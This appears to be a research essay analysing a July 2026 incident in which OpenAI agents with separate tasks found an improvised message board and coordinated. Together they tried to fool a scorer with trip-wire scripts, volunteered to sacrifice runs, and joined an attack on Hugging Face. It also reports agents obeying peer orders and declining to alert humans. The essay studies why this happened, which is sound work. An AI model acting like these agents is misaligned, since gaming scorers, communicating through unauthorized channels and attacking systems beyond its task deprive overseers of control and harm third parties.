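In Yadav and colleagues' test, a model's general ability did not predict how many tasks its group completed. Eight models are too few to rule out a relationship, but o3 completed far fewer tasks than the weaker o3-mini under the same instructions. Training on individual reward may be part of the reason, since it improves an agent's reasoning and planning but doesn't make it more willing to help others for nothing in return. If so, two equally able models can differ widely in how readily they help, depending on their other training.

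Willing agents can also fail because cooperation takes skill. In another of Anthropic's experiments, four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong one, but each agent also knew something that pointed to the right one. To succeed, an agent had to realize that its own information mattered and persuade the rest. Groups of agents using Mythos 5, the more capable model, chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups using other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, even though single agents that had all the facts were almost always right.

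More communication doesn't necessarily solve this. In *AgentWorld* (2026), a test of long collaborative tasks, GPT-5 Mini sent the most messages of the four main models but came third, succeeding in 36% of tasks. Even for the best model, less than a third of the agents' actions contributed to success. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that each chose a convention and justified it as the only natural one. Their partner could have read the same signal differently, so such agents may fail even when they are trying to cooperate.

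A group's success is also a poor measure of how its members respond to incentives. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) points out that when every member is a copy of the same model, an agent that weighs the stakes can behave exactly like one that follows a fixed rule. The study therefore varies the risk the group faces and pairs models with partners whose behaviour is fixed. The difference matters when helping requires a sacrifice, because an agent that contributes by rule may keep doing so when its sacrifice is useless, while one that weighs the stakes should stop.

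## The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents cooperated unasked

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that the company had meant to work separately found a shared message board, used it to cooperate, and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the board and, by METR's count, about 700 joined the attack. Most of the others never reached the board, so the incident shows little about how they would have behaved. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon took part, though some may have done so only briefly.

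No person at OpenAI asked the agents to cooperate. The instructions told each agent to use one specified flaw, and one agent noted in its reasoning that the task didn't tell agents to help one another. But agents on the board asked one another for help all the time, and some handed out assignments.

### Which agents cooperated, and how

Most of the agents on the board were stuck. OpenAI reports that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to use the board if OpenAI had allowed them more reasoning.

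Part of this imbalance comes from opportunity. An agent that solves its task quickly submits its answer and stops, so it has little reason to look for help and little time to come across a message board, unlike an agent with an impossible task and a budget that lasts for days. The figures therefore don't show that agents with solvable tasks would have refused to help.

Individual reward can explain much of what the agents did next. Some with the same task formed teams, and many more looked for a general way to fool the scorer, which would have helped every agent with an impossible task. An agent that can earn no reward alone has a selfish reason to join such a project if it expects to be running when the project succeeds. METR used AI agents to label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. They found an interest in the scorer in 97 cases, an interest in solutions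 or other agents' attempts in 89, and a wish to help peers or return favours in only 21. An agent could have several motives, and METR's investigators didn't have time to check the labels in detail.

The agents' extensive sharing is harder to explain. According to METR, they usually posted their discoveries without any clear benefit to their own task. Explicit trades, such as offering to run a process for another agent if it did the same in return, were rare. Agents preferred work that might help with their own task, but METR didn't notice them leaving the generally useful work to others. Some also warned newcomers not to look at the secret string for their task, to spare them an expected disqualification. By contrast, the individually rewarded agents in *s3* increasingly failed to send their numbers, although a message took only a few tokens.

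Some agents helped even when they already had what they needed. One agent, V8SAME, had extracted the secret string from its own target and posted on the board that it matched the string others had worked out by a shortcut. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said in an interview that some agents that had solved their tasks legitimately still helped the others. Posting a message takes such an agent very little effort, but a policy trained only to finish its own task quickly should submit the answer and stop.

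The agents also learned things together that they could not have learned from any number of separate attempts, as in best-of-N sampling. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it cannot see how the scorer handles it. With the board, one agent could submit while others waited to learn what happened. METR cautions that it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped overall, since the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer by the end of the period METR studied.

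### Experiments that put an agent's own score at risk

An agent called 49903 proposed observing the scorer with a small script, which METR calls a trip-wire, that would send information to the board after the agent had submitted. A faulty script could disrupt the scoring and make the agent fail. The agent would also no longer be running when the information arrived, so it could not expect to benefit from the information or from another agent returning the favor.

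Several agents near the end of their budgets tried the idea soon after 49903 posted it. One reasoned that it would never see the evidence but that leaving the script would be altruistic. The board's main coordinator took up the project only later. It appointed recruiters and told them to look for agents with little budget left. One recruit received suggestions or code from about a dozen others, and its trip-wire revealed a detail of how the scorer worked.

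Other experiments could end an agent's run immediately. One agent urged Agent 53927 to test a way of resetting its own environment, pointing out that it had only a small budget left to lose. Agent 53927 agreed and promised to report back, but it never did, and its record ends right after the test. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning one another not to repeat the test.

The volunteers that agreed to take down their own target programs may have had something to gain, because an easier copy, if it loaded, might have let them solve their tasks. If an agent had a 1% chance of success alone and an easier copy would guarantee success, the experiment would be worth trying for selfish reasons if it had more than a 1% chance of working. However, METR isn't sure whether the replacement copies were easier targets or just dummies for testing the method. The volunteer that another agent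 asked to accept "permadeath" did not have this selfish reason, because it expected the scorer to reject even a genuine success.

### What OpenAI has disclosed about the training

Most of the agents ran on an internal research model about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says it trained this model "to advance persistence and multiagent collaboration", among other abilities. It also trains its frontier models with its official collaboration tool, which lets a model launch a few subagents. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) describes collaboration between agents as "a feature, not a bug".

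OpenAI had not planned for agents to improvise their own communication channels. On May 12, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes the next day and began to leave more. OpenAI says that in other cases, agents first wrote notes to aid their memory or test a system, and agents that found the notes inferred that other agents were present. OpenAI traces this habit to training with the official tool, and training then reinforced it.

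OpenAI also reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same throughout the run, but more serious cases, such as agents passing on data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. The model had trained while an improvised message board existed, so by July its agents may have been repeating something they had learned directly rather than generalizing from the official tool.

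OpenAI does not say in its technical report whether the agents shared a reward. It says that collaboration was beneficial in training, and Noam Brown has said that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, but both statements are consistent with either shared or individual rewards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' channels as unauthorized and their actions as misaligned with their tasks. OpenAI therefore did not intend to test teamwork in July, but this description doesn't show how it had rewarded teamwork earlier.

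The claim that OpenAI used group reward is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one. Subagents that work on parts of one task produce a joint result, and the simplest way to train them is to reward them all for it. OpenAI had also used shared rewards in Dota 2 and hide-and-seek. But the LessWrong hypothesis is more specific. It requires that each agent had its own score but was rewarded for the sum of everyone's results.

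OpenAI writes in the technical report that the message board took the models outside their usual training conditions, because agents with independent tasks were collaborating through an unintended channel. If the independent tasks were part of what was unusual, OpenAI probably did not train agents on the sum of their separate scores. But the passage could also mean that only the channel was unusual.

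An example in the same report shows how individual reward could have encouraged sharing. OpenAI describes a typical message in which an agent posts its answer to one test question and asks for the answer to another. Individual reward would not normally reinforce giving answers away, but if a reply to this message helps the agent pass, training makes the whole message more probable, including the part that gives an answer. If offering an answer also makes other agents more likely to reply, giving directly benefits the giver.

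Training of this kind could explain why agents shared so freely in July, and perhaps why data sharing increased during the earlier training run. It doesn't explain the trip-wires, because an agent that leaves one won't be there to receive a reply.

### What the rival explanations predict

At least five explanations could account for the sacrifices, and more than one may be true.

| Explanation | When an agent should make a sacrifice | What would count against it |
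|---|---|---|
| Training on group reward | When the group gains more than the agent loses, even if nobody asks | Refusing a small risk that would help many others |
| Following instructions, learned as a subagent | When another agent assigns it, whatever the purpose | Sacrifices that nobody assigned |
| Giving in to pressure | After hesitating, when others insist | Volunteering without being urged |
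| Imitating human solidarity | When the situation resembles a team of people with a common cause | Large differences between models that learned from the same text |
| Seeking reward on an unsolvable task | When it has nothing to lose and the experiment might rescue it | Giving up a good chance of success |

How quickly an agent agrees could help show whether it is following instructions or giving in to pressure. If training as a subagent taught it to carry out assignments, it should act on the first clear request, whereas an agent that gives in to pressure should resist at first and agree only when others persist. The subagent explanation also assumes that OpenAI rewarded subagents for the orchestrator's result. Some published methods do this, but OpenAI has not said whether it did.

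### Agents with little to lose

The agents were seeking reward on a task they could not solve, which explains much about who volunteered. Many volunteers thought they had already lost their score, and the recruiters looked for agents that would soon run out of budget anyway. These agents had little to lose, so even a weak inclination to help could be enough to make them volunteer.

But an agent that cares only about its own reward would still need a reason to volunteer. If it has no chance of reward, it gains no more by running an experiment for others than by refusing. The volunteers' belief that they had nothing to lose explains why they didn't resist more, but something else must have led them to volunteer.

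Self-interest explains the recruiting better than the volunteering. The main coordinator had an impossible task and believed it had spoiled its own score by seeing the secret string. It also had a large budget left, so it could have used anything the volunteers discovered. An agent rewarded only for its own result would have good reason to persuade others to take such risks for it.

Agent 49903's decision to remove its own trip-wire just before submitting also fits self-interest, because removing it was clearly the right choice if only the agent's own score mattered. The trip-wire would have reported on the scorer and also tested a way to tamper with the result. The agent estimated that this would help in fewer than 5% of cases but might carry more than a 20% risk of making it fail. It was also over 90% confident in the evidence for the secret string that others had worked out.

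METR believes the agent weighed the benefit of its discovery against the risk to its own task, but the published reasoning doesn't make clear whether it counted the benefit to others. If it had valued their success as much as its own, it could easily have decided differently. For example, if the information raised the chances of success of 300 other agents by 0.1 percentage points each, the expected gain would be 0.3 successes, more than the 0.2 the agent stood to lose.

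The case therefore counts against the idea that the agent habitually makes sacrifices whenever the group might benefit, but it does not rule out group-reward training. The agent may have thought the board already had enough evidence, or OpenAI may have trained it on a mix of individual and group reward in which its own result counted for much more than anyone else's.

### Orders and pressure

Requests from other agents clearly influenced some volunteers. The agent that had hesitated because of its very large remaining budget agreed after others told it to "SACRIFICE_FINAL_NOW", but it gave its own poor prospects as the reason. METR could not determine how the experiment went.

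Another agent, KAM1196A, first promised to take down its target, reasoning that the coordinator expected a sacrifice and that it should "obey collective". It then tried to postpone the experiment by two hours. A second agent urged it to keep its word, arguing that KAM1196A had no score left to lose and that the information would save hundreds. KAM1196A hesitated because the step was irreversible and it didn't want to throw away its remaining budget. It decided to go ahead, citing fairness, the value to many others and its own poor prospects. Its reasoning suggests that it carried out the experiment, but METR did not confirm this.

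This case gives some support to all five explanations. KAM1196A agreed at first because it thought it should obey, but it later resisted and needed persuading. It appealed to fairness as a person might, considered how much the others would gain, and believed it had little to lose. Since these reasons all favored cooperating, the case doesn't show which one was decisive, or whether the stated reasons caused the decision.

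Agents often treated messages on the board as rules. One obeyed an order to wait even though it could see many others disobeying. Another wanted to replace a shared file whose owner had stopped responding. It looked for a precedent, announced a countdown and acted only when nobody objected. But these rules didn't always restrain agents. One gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and then went ahead. Another, however, judged the Hugging Face attack malicious and stayed out of it.

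OpenAI considers messages from peers one of three main factors in the incident, along with impossible tasks and the models' persistence. It plans to train agents to be more robust to messages that arrive through unverified channels. This fits the view that agents took the board's messages as instructions, but in METR's sample of 100 agents that joined the attack, only 25 appeared to be motivated by a direct assignment or a division of labour.

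The early trip-wires are harder to explain by obedience or pressure. Agent 49903 suggested the idea, but the first volunteers took it up before the coordinator began assigning the work. A subagent trained to follow instructions has no obvious reason to risk its own score because of a suggestion. It might still have learned to look for useful work around it, and then a suggestion could be enough.

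The agents' requests almost always served a shared project, so obeying them and helping the group usually required the same action. An order that was burdensome to obey and plainly useless to the group would better distinguish obedience from concern for the group's result, because an agent with that concern should refuse it. METR describes no such order.

### Concern for the group and human solidarity

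The early trip-wires support the group-reward explanation because the agents that left them expected only others to benefit. One agent also wondered in its reasoning whether another's success would improve its own score, then decided to help anyway because it would be altruistic and it had plenty of budget left. An agent that had sometimes shared rewards in training, as in Baker's experiment, might well be unsure whether it was sharing them now. But this remark is weak evidence, because it is a single paraphrase and an agent could wonder the same thing just because it was in an unfamiliar situation.

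The way agents chose volunteers also fits group reward. If one agent has to fail so that many can learn, the group loses least by choosing an agent that would probably fail anyway. The warnings after agent 53927's test fit too, since repeating the test would have sacrificed another agent without providing new information. However, self-interested recruiters would also choose agents with little to lose, because they would be easiest to persuade.

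The agents often wrote like members of a human team. They congratulated one another on discoveries and apologized for false alarms, and one expressed concern that it might be unfair to keep a discovery to itself. A language model can learn all of this from human text, including the idea of sacrificing oneself for a group. It would probably use such language whatever the cause of its behaviour, so the language alone is weak evidence of the cause.

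Human text also contains many examples of people reporting their colleagues' wrongdoing. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human or reporting the activity elsewhere. No agent did so, even though many recognized that the attack was outside their task. If the agents were imitating people, they imitated team loyalty much more readily than whistle-blowing, and their later training or the situation must explain why.

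METR found 1,074 transcripts in which agents running OpenAI's research model had interacted with the board, and 122 in which GPT-5.6 Sol agents had. It also estimates that about 5% of the 700 agents in the attack, or roughly 35, were GPT-5.6 Sol agents. By this rough calculation, about 29% of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents that used the board joined the attack, compared with about 62% of the research model's agents.

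This difference is consistent with collaboration training having made the research model more cooperative. But OpenAI also trained that model to be persistent, and its agents may have had larger budgets or arrived at a different time. GPT-5.6 Sol may also have been more reluctant to hack a company but no less willing to help other agents. If both models learned from similar human text, that text alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Anthropic's models, which presumably also learned from similar text, coordinated less smoothly in the company's experiments, but those experiments didn't give them a comparable chance to give up a score to help others.

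### How much one incident can establish

The incident shows that agents can cooperate on a large scale when each has a separate task and score, and that some will risk their own score for others. Separate test scores are therefore not enough to prevent cooperation. But the incident does not show whether the agents could have developed this behaviour if OpenAI had trained them only with individual reward.

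If the research model's training included no group reward, its agents would be a counterexample to the strict claim that group reward is necessary, provided that at least some volunteers really expected to lose something. Training that included group reward would not prove the claim, because the agents might have made the same sacrifices without it. OpenAI has disclosed too little for outsiders to tell whether the training included group reward, and it redacted some details about the training from METR's report.

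The about 1,200 agents that took part don't count as independent tests, because most were copies of one model and they read the same messages. If one agent's argument persuaded a volunteer, others could copy it and use it on agents that were likely to respond in the same way. There was also no comparison group with the same tasks and message board but a different training history.

The published cases may not be representative either. The transcripts were so long that METR used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarize them. METR found that these copies often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript they were reading. It warns that its account may therefore present the agents' reasoning too charitably and exaggerate how well they coordinated. An apparent act of altruism could look less impressive in the full transcript.

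The incident can still change how likely the group-reward explanation seems. Suppose sacrifices like these are twice as likely if OpenAI used group reward as if it did not. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely should then raise the probability of group reward to two thirds, and someone who started at 20% should raise it to 33%. The factor of two is only an assumption, and the true factor would be smaller if obedience or human text often produced the same behaviour.

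OpenAI could test this directly, because it has kept the research model in restricted storage. It could put copies in a similar but properly isolated situation and change one condition at a time. Varying how many agents a sacrifice would help, or how the request is worded, would help distinguish concern for the group from obedience or pressure. Telling some agents that their own score is still safe would show how much they are willing to give up. Comparing versions of the model saved before and after its multi-agent training would help show whether the willingness to sacrifice came from that training or was already there.
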